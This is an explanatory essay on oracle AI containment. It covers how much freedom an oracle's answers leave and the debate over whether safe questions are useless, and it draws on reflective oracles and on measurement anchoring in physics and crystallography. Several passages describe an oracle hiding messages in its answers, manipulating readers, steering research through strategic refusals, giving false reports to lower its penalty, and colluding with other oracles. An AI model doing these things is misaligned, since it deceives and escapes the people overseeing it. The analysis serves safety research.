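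A short list can also include a harmful answer if the designers misjudge the situation. One comment on the contest describes a scenario in which a hostile AI is about to emerge and, if it took power, would give the oracle the highest possible reward. If one of the listed courses of action would stop that AI, the oracle would recommend a different one, and it could do so without hiding a message in its answer.

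#### When safe answers combine

Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination, so the list protects people only if the oracle optimizes each answer separately. Armstrong therefore specifies that the oracle runs for a single episode, receives its reward by the end of the episode, and answers no further questions before it ends.

Using a different oracle for each answer may not help. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. The designers could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle would choose from 32 messages that the designers consider safe, but together the two could produce any of 1,024 combinations, which the designers have not checked.

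If neither oracle receives its reward until both have answered, each could supply half of a dangerous message. Their readers might then release them, and both oracles would gain more than they could by answering correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that people should verify the first answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before consulting the second.

Some questions can easily be split into parts that people can check one at a time. For example, people who want the prime factors of 12,673 can ask one oracle for the smallest, confirm with a few divisions that it is 19, and only then ask another oracle for the next factor, 23. They can't do this with the combination for a lock that opens only when all ten of its switches are correct, because nobody can test the first five switches separately.

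### How much freedom each kind of target leaves

A physical constant leaves the oracle very little freedom if the question specifies how to write the answer. The ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, rounded to the nearest whole number, is 1836, and no other answer is acceptable. If people accept any whole number within 1% of the true value, the oracle can choose from 37 numbers and convey 5.2 bits through its choice.

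The oracle gains more freedom if people ask for more precision than they can check. Suppose it gives ten digits and laboratories can confirm only the first seven. People would have no grounds to reject any of the 1,000 endings, so the oracle could use the last three digits to convey about 10 bits. Most of those endings would be false, so N has to count every answer that would pass the available check, including false ones.

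Similarly, a program that doesn't use randomness produces only one output for a given input, and anyone with enough computing power can check that output by running the program. This leaves the oracle 0 bits of choice in the content. But if the calculation is too long to repeat and there is no shorter way to check it, the oracle could alter digits without anybody noticing.

For mathematical statements, the machine's freedom to choose its answer depends on whether people ask for a verdict or a proof. A checked verdict leaves the machine up to 1 bit of freedom, because it can still claim failure, while a proof of the same theorem may leave it hundreds of bits or more.

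A protein may have one shape under the stated conditions but many possible descriptions. Turning or moving the axes changes the coordinates without changing the shape, and laboratory measurements leave some uncertainty about each position. Suppose the oracle gives three coordinates for each of an enzyme's 300 amino acids, and the measurements can't distinguish between two neighbouring values of each coordinate. The oracle then has 900 independent two-way choices and can use them to convey 900 bits. Fixing the axes and rounding the coordinates more coarsely would remove most of this freedom.

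Asking for a new molecule that blocks the enzyme is different because many molecules might work, and they could have different effects on the rest of the body. A message hidden in a proof does nothing until a person or a machine reads it, but a drug acts on the patient who takes it even if nobody learns why the oracle chose it. A laboratory can test the fixed fact of whether a particular molecule blocks the enzyme, but a molecule that also slowly damages the liver would pass that test. The people who asked would miss the damage unless they had thought to test for it too.

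## The objection that safe questions are useless and useful ones unsafe

Narrower questions leave an oracle less choice, but people also learn less from the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that by the time designers have restricted an oracle enough to trust it, they no longer have any important use for it. He set out the argument in a dialogue, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles that he helped to set up in the mid-2010s. The dialogue is undated, and much of it is still in note form.

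Its title refers to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a list of axioms about sets. Together with the axiom of choice, these axioms are the most common foundation of mathematics.

### From a sealed chamber to a single bit

In the dialogue, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that its designers may get its goals wrong, so that it pursues something other than answering. Its safety then depends on whether they can give it a stable goal of only answering questions, which is hard to specify formally. Leaving goals out would not help, as Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness*, because a machine needs goals to decide what to learn and how to search for an answer.

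Bob also sees a drawback to the restriction when he compares the oracle with a genie, an AI that carries out commands in the world. A genie that could build advanced nanotechnology might prevent other AIs from becoming superintelligent, at least for a while. An oracle could explain how to build such a genie, but following its instructions would be no safer than building the genie directly.

Bob's comparison can be written as a product of two probabilities:

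chance of success = P(the system is safe) × P(people avert catastrophe with it, if it is safe)

Suppose a genie has a 10% chance of being safe and, if safe, a 50% chance of being useful enough, for a 5% chance of being both. An oracle that is twice as likely to be safe but a tenth as likely to be useful enough has a 20% × 5% = 1% chance of being both. By this measure, the oracle is better only if it gains proportionally more in safety than it loses in usefulness. This calculation leaves out Alice's point that a failed oracle would do less damage than a failed genie. That difference matters less if, as Bob assumes, other people are about to build dangerous AIs anyway.

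Alice then adds restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots attached and a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that people can't anticipate every strategy of a machine far more intelligent than they are, and that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, so that it can't work out how its calculations affect those waves. Bob says it could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice suggests not telling it about people, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code.

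So Alice limits each answer to a few bits. When Bob points out that the machine could still send signals through its timing, she fixes the timing too. Bob asks what use so few bits could be. Alice would ask which of two policies offers the better way out of the danger from AI, which takes only one bit to answer. Nobody could check the answer, but Alice trusts it because she thinks that the machine can't coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet, and that people are honourable and would keep a bargain with it. Bob insists that it can coordinate with future AIs, so its recommendation might steer the world towards a hostile AI.

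Alice's last design changes the question as well as the channel. People choose the theorems in advance, and the machine outputs proofs of them in ZF. A proof checker returns 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, without anyone reading the proof. Thermite, a powder that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this system might work, but says it is now useless.

Even this design leaves the machine some influence, because it can withhold a proof and so cause a 0. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022), a blog post that builds on the dialogue, describes how a machine could use such refusals to steer people from one line of questions to another, and so towards a plan of its choosing. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle.

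### Pivotal uses

When Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, Bob asks how that would save the world. He is looking for a pivotal use, one large enough to end the period in which other AI systems could cause catastrophe. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term slightly more broadly, to include acts that drastically raise the chance of a good outcome.

One of its examples is a genie that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend, but each would have about 27 years to work on it for every day their competitors had. Arbital's list of achievements that would not be pivotal includes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

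Arbital explains the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Someone deals cards until an ace appears. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Dealing 1% faster or slower would not be pivotal either.

The standard is strict because almost any achievement might indirectly help with alignment. A machine that proves theorems would advance mathematics, which alignment researchers use, but so many other things contribute to mathematical progress that one more is unlikely to change the odds much. Alice objects that the machine could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob doesn't dispute that some fields would be decades ahead, but he denies that these would include the fields that matter most for AI safety.

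*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that humanity could change course through many acts by many people and institutions instead of a single act, which would take more coordination but might involve less extreme risks. If so, Alice's two centuries of mathematics could be worthwhile even though they would not end the danger by themselves. She would still have to show that their contribution was large, and Bob next argues that it would be tiny.

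### Knowing what to prove

Bob bases this argument on MIRI's research, where most of the work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them. Its researchers have hardly ever known exactly which theorem they wanted while being unsure whether it followed from ZF, and when this happened, it lasted perhaps a week. Bob estimates that if MIRI had had the machine throughout its history, its field would be a week or a month ahead.

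This estimate comes from one researcher's experience of one institute, and MIRI's subject had unusually few precise questions. MIRI was looking for concepts such as the tiling agent, an AI that can build successors that keep its goals. Finding the right definition of such a concept is much of the work. A field with a long list of exact conjectures would gain more from a machine that settled them.

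In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt doubts that a present-day AI tool speeds up research much if it makes it easier to find a lemma in a paper but no easier to have a good idea. An oracle that could prove the lemma would remove a bigger obstacle, but the mathematician would still have to come up with the idea.

Alice's two hundred years of progress also depends on people learning from the proofs, which her design destroys. In the discussion of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, one reader asked what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would offer that mathematicians couldn't get by assuming it was true. Another replied that proving such a statement usually requires understanding deeper and more general structures. For example, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem brought massive progress on a broader conjecture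 about modularity, which mathematicians proved in full a few years later. Similarly, solving cubic equations led mathematicians to complex numbers. Alice's checker would have output only a 1 for Wiles's proof, so mathematicians would not have learned his methods from it.

Alice therefore suggests letting the machine propose theorems, such as one that shows the form of a tiling agent. This would help with the difficult part of MIRI's work, but Bob fears that the machine would hide a deadly trick in the framework it proposed. Researchers already know of several ways an AI's decision-making can go wrong. In Pascal's mugging, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every other consideration. An AI might also give in to blackmail. A framework could contain such a weakness even if everything the machine proved about it was true, because the theorem might not cover the weakness. As with the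 drug that damages the liver, using the answer would harm people even if it contained no hidden message.

Proving theorems is harder to separate from proposing them than the dialogue suggests. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (azsantosk, 2022) quotes a debate with the researcher Richard Ngo in which Yudkowsky himself remarks that people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. A machine that proves a hard theorem would probably have to come up with many intermediate statements. The safe system and the dangerous one might then be the same machine, differing only in how much of its work people see.

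### Defences of the mathematical oracle

In 2010, Paul Christiano was much more hopeful than Bob. His *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* considers constraint satisfaction problems, in which people look for a message that meets many conditions a computer can check. The message might be a proof of a theorem or a physical theory that accounts for many unexplained experimental results. Christiano strongly suspected that safe solutions to such problems would make "friendliness", meaning an AI whose goals are good for humanity, astronomically easier to achieve. He thought people would probably not have to confine the machine for long, because they could use its solutions to reach a more stable situation.

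He added that people would have to use the solutions very carefully, and he left open whether they would be enough. He did not think confining a hostile AI was a good idea, but considered it worth studying because people might not control when such an AI became possible. He later admitted that his scheme for extracting solutions fails, but that doesn't settle whether safe solutions would be valuable if people could get them. He didn't say which constraint problems a safety researcher should pose, which is what Bob wants to know.

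One proposal for a self-improving mathematical oracle suggested that a safety team could use it to solve any parts of their research they had already specified mathematically, and to prove that an AI has the properties it is supposed to have. But someone could also ask the oracle for a program that meets the mathematical definition of a utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action that best serves its goal. Whether a program meets that definition is a fixed fact, but a correct answer could be a dangerous agent.

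Azsantosk proposes using a mathematical AI to raise money. People who understand both mathematics and an industry would turn commercial problems in finance, materials science or nuclear energy into formal ones. The profits, perhaps more than $100 billion, would pay for an international organisation that watches for dangerous AI research and helps to enforce bans on it. Azsantosk puts the annual budgets of two American intelligence agencies, the NSA and the CIA, at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would fund both for four years. The AI might also break widely used encryption and find unknown flaws in software, which would help the organisation gather intelligence.

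A commenter objected that these were two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it, and azsantosk agreed. The money could equally come from a rich donor, and the hardest part, persuading governments to support a ban, doesn't involve the oracle. The proposal to break encryption also shows that a question can be dangerous to answer even when it has a fixed target and a checkable answer.

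### Theorems that people state and only a machine can prove

People could state a theorem whose truth matters a great deal but which only a machine can prove. An oracle that proved it would give an important verdict without making suggestions that nobody could trust, so the dilemma might not cover every case.

Yudkowsky accepts that such a theorem is possible in principle. In the debate with Ngo, he imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He said that if one proof could save the world, finding it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He also thought a suitable prover might be much easier to build safely than a general AI. It could use a huge store of shallow patterns and a very deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do, though he wasn't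 sure this would work.

*Pivotal act* similarly allows that a reader may one day think of a clever use for the provability oracle, in which case MIRI would make it a high priority. Arbital's *Oracle* says that people might be able to build the system but can't see how to save the world with it. The claim that safe questions are useless is therefore based on the failure so far to find a useful one, and a single good example would refute it.

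Sometimes a verdict is all that people need. Suppose engineers write a program that handles secret keys, along with a formal statement that no input can make it reveal one. If Alice's checker returns 1, they know the statement is true and can use the program without reading the proof. Engineers already prove statements of this kind about real software. The same method would work for an advanced AI if somebody could define mathematically what it means for the AI to be safe. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* concedes that the lack of mathematical definitions for the important questions is the main obstacle.

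Verdicts also cover more than pure mathematics. One comment on the dialogue at Arbital describes the provability oracle as equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Many practical problems can take this form if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* lists protein folding, proof search, and the design of hardware and software to a specification as examples.

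For most of these problems, people want the solution, not just to know that one exists. A reader of *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* made this objection about nanotechnology. If the checker returned 1, people would know that a design meeting their specification was possible, but producing one might still be extremely hard. If they read the machine's own design, the machine could again choose which design they got. To avoid this, the post proposes extracting a single predetermined solution through a series of checked questions. It then rates what people could do with such an oracle.

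| Use | Is it possible? | Is it pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware, finding security flaws, breaking encryption | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Designing more capable AI | Probably | No |
| Designing AI whose workings people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

None of these uses is both likely to be possible and likely to be pivotal. Nanotechnology is rated uncertain because nobody knows how hard it would be to specify a suitable device mathematically. The last use depends on whether people can define a class of programs they would understand. Even then, a program from that class could be unsafe for ordinary reasons, such as scoring well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. These ratings give Bob's argument a different basis, that people don't yet know how to ask the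 most useful questions, even though an oracle could answer them with a single checked bit or a single predetermined design.

A fast oracle might help researchers learn which definitions lead to contradictions and which have the consequences they hoped for. Bob's estimate of a week or a month is for researchers who, like MIRI's, only occasionally had a theorem to settle. If a verdict took one minute, a researcher could test 480 statements in an eight-hour day. Researchers would still have to think of the definitions, but they could try many more that turn out to be bad. The machine would also have up to 480 chances a day to pretend that it had failed, and each could influence what the researcher tried next. Usefulness and risk would both grow with the number of questions, so people could choose a level of each between those of Alice's box and those of a machine that designs AI.

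How useful an oracle's answers could be without being unsafe depends on four questions. Which facts stay fixed once people act on the answers? Can people remove the machine's choice among true answers and still get a useful one? Does the fact that an answer is fixed limit what a system will do to find it? And how much can such questions help science, safety and whoever controls the oracle?

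## Which facts stay fixed once people act on the answers

People can only score an oracle against a record of a fact, such as a proof checker's verdict, a program's printout, a table of recommended constants or an entry in a database of protein structures. People also make these records, and they may have read the oracle's answer first. The definition of a fixed target covers only the fact. If the record can change while the fact stays fixed, an oracle may score well with a wrong answer.

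### Theorems and programs that refer to the oracle

Most mathematical facts, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture has a proof, stay the same whatever the oracle answers. The exceptions are statements about the oracle itself, which are easy to write because formal mathematics can describe computer programs, and a program can contain a description of its own code.

Two short programs each send the oracle the question, "Will this program output 1?" The opposite program outputs 0 if the oracle says yes and 1 if it says no, so neither answer is correct. The echo program outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, so both answers are correct. The opposite program resembles the town fair described earlier that always draws 30 thousand more visitors than the forecast, and the echo program resembles the fair whose attendance always equals the forecast.

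Letting the oracle reply with a probability does not solve the problem. Suppose both programs treat any probability of 0.5 or more as a yes, and the designers score the oracle by squared error. The best reply for the opposite program is 0.5, which makes the program output 0 and gives an error of 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. For the echo program, replies of 0 and 1 both earn a perfect score, so the oracle decides the output.

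People can avoid the difficulty by adding a condition, as in the Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues. They can ask what the program will output if the oracle says yes, and what it will output if the oracle says no. Both answers are fixed, but anyone could get them by reading the program's code.

Heitzig's rule, under which the oracle reports the smallest self-consistent set, also gives exactly one reply for each program. Suppose both programs output 0 when they receive no reply or a set with two members. The rule then gives {0, 1} for the opposite program, which in effect means that the question has no single answer. For the echo program it gives {0}, but only because the programmer made 0 the default.

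#### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed that a device can answer all such questions consistently if it may answer some of them at random. Their oracle is a mathematical idealisation, not an AI. It receives a program M and a probability p, and it replies 1 or 0 to indicate whether M returns 1 with a probability above or below p. M may consult the same oracle while it runs. Two rules apply:

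- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always replies 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always replies 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that obeys both rules for every program that has probability 1 of halting and returning 0 or 1.

For the opposite program, set p = 0.5 and let q be the probability that the oracle replies 1. The program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 0.5, the program would return 1 more than half the time, and the first rule would require q = 1. If q were above 0.5, the second rule would require q = 0. Each result contradicts the assumption about q, so q must be 0.5, and the program outputs each value half the time.

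The echo program returns 1 with probability q, and q = 0, q = 0.5 and q = 1 all satisfy the rules. Random replies remove the contradiction in the opposite program, but they don't determine what the echo program will do.

The same thing happens when people, or programs acting for them, consult the oracle about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use reflective oracles to study games in which players try to predict one another. They prove that the players reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability one half, and the oracle's replies supply the randomness.

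They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and will be safe if both keep left or both keep right. Both outcomes are equilibria, so an oracle that obeys every rule can still determine which side they use. Even in a world made entirely of computations, then, an oracle can have a choice of answers when asked what its own readers will do.

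An ordinary computer cannot simply look up a reflective oracle's replies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes limit-computable strategies based on these oracles. This means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, though nobody can generally tell when it has settled.

#### Logical induction

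*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that reaches a similar compromise gradually. It assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises them each day, while a slower process produces proofs. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Roughly, the prices are good enough if no fast trading strategy that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

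Suppose that for each day n, traders can buy and sell shares in the sentence "On day n, the program gives this sentence a probability below 80%." If the price that day is 60 cents, the sentence is true and the share is worth a dollar, so traders should buy. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents, eventually coming so close that no fast trader can tell which side it will fall on.

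They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. As you become more confident that the claim is true, you have more reason to doubt it, and as you doubt it more, you have more reason to believe it, so your estimate hovers around 80%.

The price is reasonable, since the share of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%. But a reader learns almost nothing from it, because the figure comes from the wording of the sentence. If the sentence had said 30%, the price would have approached 30 cents. The theorem doesn't cover the reverse sentence, which says that its own price will be above 80 cents. That sentence would be true at a price of a dollar and false at a price of zero, so traders could not profit from either price.

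#### A copy of the oracle inside the question

After day n, anyone with enough computing power can work out the exact price and whether the sentence was true. So the sentence had a definite truth value, although the program could not state it with confidence in time. This shows a gap in the formal test for a fixed target, which checks whether the target would change if someone set the forecast by hand.

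Suppose the opposite program contains a copy of the oracle's code instead of a connection to the oracle. If a prankster changes the reply on the oracle's screen, the copy is unaffected, so the program's output stays the same. The target therefore passes the test and has one correct answer. But if the oracle doesn't use randomness, it gives the same reply as its copy, so it is always wrong about the program, though a different oracle could get the answer right.

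The test detects only what the printed answer causes, so it misses cases where the answer and the target come from the same computation. Whoever chooses the questions therefore has to check separately that a question doesn't include the oracle, a copy of it, or a program that predicts its replies. No general method can find every disguised copy, but there is little reason to suspect one in an old conjecture about prime numbers.

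#### Who decides when to settle a question

In mathematics, the record of a fact can be almost as secure as the fact itself if the oracle supplies a formal proof and nobody tampers with the proof checker.

If the oracle gives only a probability, its answer can't be graded until somebody settles the conjecture, and the answer may influence whether anybody tries. Suppose an oracle assigns a 70% chance to a conjecture being provable. An honest report of 0.7 encourages mathematicians to work on it, and they settle it half the time. A report of 0.5 discourages them, and they settle it one time in ten. If designers count the squared error only when the conjecture is settled, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105 for the honest report and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for the false one. The false report has the lower penalty even though the oracle can't change whether the conjecture is provable or what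 any recorded verdict says. Designers can prevent this by grading only conjectures that someone will settle whatever the oracle answers.

### Computations that wait for their input

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate two kinds of uncertainty using a computer with an input wire and an output wire. A person who knows the program may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, so somebody has to look at the coin to find the answer. Or they may know the input and only need more time to think to work out the result, as with whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

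An oracle's reply can influence a fact only if the fact isn't settled before the oracle replies. If someone has already tossed a coin, no reply can change how it landed, even though nobody could deduce the result by thought alone. But a reply given before the toss could affect who tosses the coin or whether anyone does. A program's output is fixed if the program and its input are both final before the oracle replies, even if nobody knows the input yet.

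For example, people could publish a program that takes the attendance at Saturday's fair and prints whether it exceeds 40 thousand. The program's text is fixed from the start, but its output depends on how many people come. Asking the oracle on Friday what the program will print is therefore asking it to forecast the fair's attendance.

Some inputs are also easy to overlook. A program may read the clock, download a web page, draw random numbers from its hardware or round decimals differently on another machine. People can keep the inputs fixed by storing all of them in a file before asking the question and publishing a short digital fingerprint of that file, which would no longer match if anyone edited it.

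Freezing the input can change what the question is about. A simulation of next year's economy has a fixed output if it runs on a file of last year's data, but the economy may turn out differently, especially if ministers act on the result. The oracle's answer would be a fact about the simulation, and people would still have to decide how far to trust the simulation as a guide to the economy.

The record is the result of running the program. Several groups can run it on separate computers and compare results, so they should notice if one of them makes an error. This check fails if the computation takes too long for anyone to repeat.

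### Constants and the tables that list them

An oracle cannot change the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's by announcing it, and no wording of the question can make the ratio depend on the oracle, whereas a question about a program can be worded so that its answer does. The recorded value of the ratio, however, is a human estimate. According to Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, the physicist Raymond Birge began the regular adjustment of the physical constants in 1929. An adjustment uses the best measurements then available to produce a mutually consistent set of temporary recommended values.

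Another physicist, Jesse DuMond, explained the method in *Physics Today*. Accepted theories link the constants, so an error in one can spread to others. Physicists therefore look for values that satisfy all the theoretical relationships while departing as little as possible from a carefully selected list of measurements. DuMond noted that some measurements always conflict noticeably with the consensus, so the recommended values depend partly on which measurements people trust.

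Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values with later ones and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, about 7% fell outside a range that should have excluded only 2%.

Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), a much larger study, examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. If errors followed the usual bell curve, two results would differ by five times their stated uncertainty about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times as often, or in about one comparison in 17. So an oracle that reported the true value could still lose marks because of a bad measurement. These studies don't show that anyone copied earlier results,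 since an unknown flaw in the equipment would also make the stated errors too small.

#### How measurements of light followed one another

Measurements of the speed of light provide clearer evidence of copying. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, recounts how they clustered around a wrong value from 1935 to 1941 and then moved sharply. The table compares some of these measurements with today's value of 299,792.458 kilometres per second.

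| Source | Value (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Distance from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
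| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 |

Birge looked back on the episode in 1957. Six investigators had used four different methods to obtain eight results, which agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors would suggest. Each method had its own possible faults, and there was no obvious reason for all the faults to shift the results in the same direction by the same amount. Birge's explanation was that a new instrument at first gives results far from the accepted value, so the investigator looks for sources of error until the result is close, and then stops.

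Isaac points out that Birge himself probably contributed. Birge had already suggested 299,776 in 1934. He also divided the 1935 data into good and bad observations and based the stated uncertainty of 6 only on the good ones. Using all the data would have given an uncertainty of about 13, and the result would then have differed from the modern value by only 1.3 times its uncertainty.

Part of the correction came from people who needed an accurate value for practical work. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals between an aircraft and stations on the ground. The official speed of light gave distances that were systematically wrong, and using a higher speed removed most of the discrepancy. Carl Aslakson found the same problem while surveying with an American radar system. After checking his equipment and calculations, he worked backwards from known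 distances to find the speed of light. In a separate analysis for the Army Map Service, Mary Jane Camplair found a correction that implied almost the same speed.

#### What anchoring does to an oracle's score

Suppose people in 1942 had trained an oracle on Birge's table, which gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometres per second. The oracle would have earned a perfect score for reporting that figure and lost points for reporting today's value, which is higher by 16 kilometres per second, about four times the uncertainty that Birge stated. If a record contains an error, training rewards the oracle for predicting the error.

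The oracle's own answer could become the next accepted value. Let c be nature's value, x the oracle's answer and r the value that laboratories record after reading it. If they give a weight w to what they expect to find, then

r = (1 − w)·c + w·x

This is the equation for the town fair, with b equal to w. The difference between the answer and the record is

x − r = (1 − w)·(x − c)

For any w below 1, this difference is zero only when x = c, so the oracle still scores best by telling the truth. But the penalty for lying shrinks as w approaches 1. With w = 0.9, an answer that is wrong by 10 units appears to be wrong by 1, and its squared error falls from 100 to 1. An oracle with a modest reason to prefer a false answer might accept that penalty. With w = 1, laboratories would confirm any answer it gave.

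#### Blind analysis

Physicists counter this bias by hiding the result from themselves until the analysis is complete. Somebody adds a secret number to the data, so the experimenters don't know whether their result agrees with the accepted one and can't stop searching for errors when it does.

Isaac describes how a team at Fermilab did this for its 2021 measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider slightly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the data, each with its own additional secret offset. The team removed those six offsets only when every group had finished, and corrected the clock after comparing the results and deciding to publish.

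Researchers at NIST, the American national measurement institute, used a similar method for the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. They spent ten years repeating an experiment that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures had carried out in France. Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards the French one, so he asked a colleague to subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. In 2022 he was about to open the envelope when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024.

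The result did not match the French value. NIST's April 2026 announcement gives the gravitational constant as 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, 0.0235% lower. The abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 × 10⁻¹¹ and a difference of 0.0281%. That difference is more than nine times the uncertainty the team gave for its own result. So there is no agreed measurement against which to check an oracle's five-digit answer, although the constant presumably has only one true value.

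Blinding also can't remove a fault in the apparatus. NIST used the French team's balance, with some modifications. Both laboratories ran it in two ways, letting it twist freely and holding it still with an electrical force. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026) reports that the free method gave the higher value in both laboratories. In the French data the difference was 106 parts per million with an uncertainty of 104, so it could easily be chance.

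An oracle's designers could apply the same principle by sealing its answer until the laboratory has finished measuring. The erasures in the counterfactual oracle would have this effect, since nobody reads the answer before the measurement. Sealing the answer would not stop laboratories from drifting towards older published values, so they would also have to blind their own analysis.

#### Constants that are exact by definition

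Some constants no longer have a measured value in standard units. Brian Koberlein explains that measurements of the speed of light end in 1983, because scientists then used that speed to define the metre. Light travels exactly 299,792,458 metres in a second because a metre is now the distance light covers in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

In 2019 the international system of units (SI) extended this approach to four more constants, including the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Until then, a metal cylinder kept near Paris had defined the kilogram, and laboratories measured the Planck constant against it. Now the constant's value is fixed, and laboratories use it to measure the kilogram. *A determination of the local acceleration of gravity* (Leaman, Haddad and colleagues, 2014) describes part of the preparation for this change, a balance that NIST was building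 to determine mass from an exact Planck constant with an uncertainty of a few parts in 100 million.

No oracle can change these numbers, but by asking for them we would learn only what a committee decided. That decision also depended on earlier measurements. If scientists had defined the metre in 1942 using Birge's recommended value for the speed of light, the metre would be about 0.055 millimetres longer today, and his value would have been correct by definition ever since. A ratio such as the proton's mass to the electron's has no units, so nobody can set its value by redefining a unit.

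### Protein structures and the models behind them

A chain of amino acids folds according to physics, whatever anyone predicts, but it may have more than one shape. Haemoglobin changes shape when it binds oxygen, and many enzymes close around the molecules they act on. Temperature and acidity also affect the shape. If a question doesn't specify the conditions and the protein's state, several answers may be correct, and the record will contain whichever shape a laboratory managed to capture. People therefore need to name both, for example by asking about haemoglobin with oxygen bound at a given temperature and acidity.

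They also have to name the exact chain. The surface protein of an already sequenced flu strain is a fixed target, but predicting the surface protein of next winter's dominant strain could influence which vaccine people receive and therefore which strains spread. The physics would stay the same but could act on a different protein, just as a program that waits for its input can receive a different one.

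The experimental record is harder to protect from the influence of predictions. Most experimental protein structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into thousands of spots. The detector measures the strength of the wave that makes each spot but not its phase, the position of its peaks. Crystallographers need both to map the protein. In a common method called molecular replacement, they take the missing phases from a model of a similar protein or from a predicted model of the protein itself. If they use a prediction, the map they check it against depends partly on that prediction.

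To see how large this bias can be, suppose a wave has a true strength of 10, and atoms wrongly included in the model add a spurious wave of strength 1. If the two waves are in step, the model's wave has a strength of 11. The measured strength of 10 replaces it, so the error disappears. If they are a quarter of a cycle out of step, the spurious wave changes almost only the phase, which nobody measured, so nearly all of the error remains.

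Averaged over many spots and all possible timings, about half of a small error remains. The nonexistent atoms appear in the map at the predicted positions, with roughly half their normal density, and a crystallographer who expects to see them may well keep them. In the earlier equation, w is 0.5, so a squared error measured against this map is a quarter of its true size.

Crystallographers can reduce the bias in several ways. They can draw a map from twice the measured strength minus the model's strength, which cancels the average error when it is small. They can leave a doubtful part out of the model and see whether the map still shows it. They also set aside some of the spots, typically 5% to 10%, while fitting the structure and test the result against them. Or they can add heavy atoms to the crystal and work out the phases without a model of the protein.

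A badly wrong prediction usually gives such poor phases that no recognisable protein appears. The errors most likely to reach the record are therefore small and plausible, such as a loop of the chain in a position it doesn't normally occupy.

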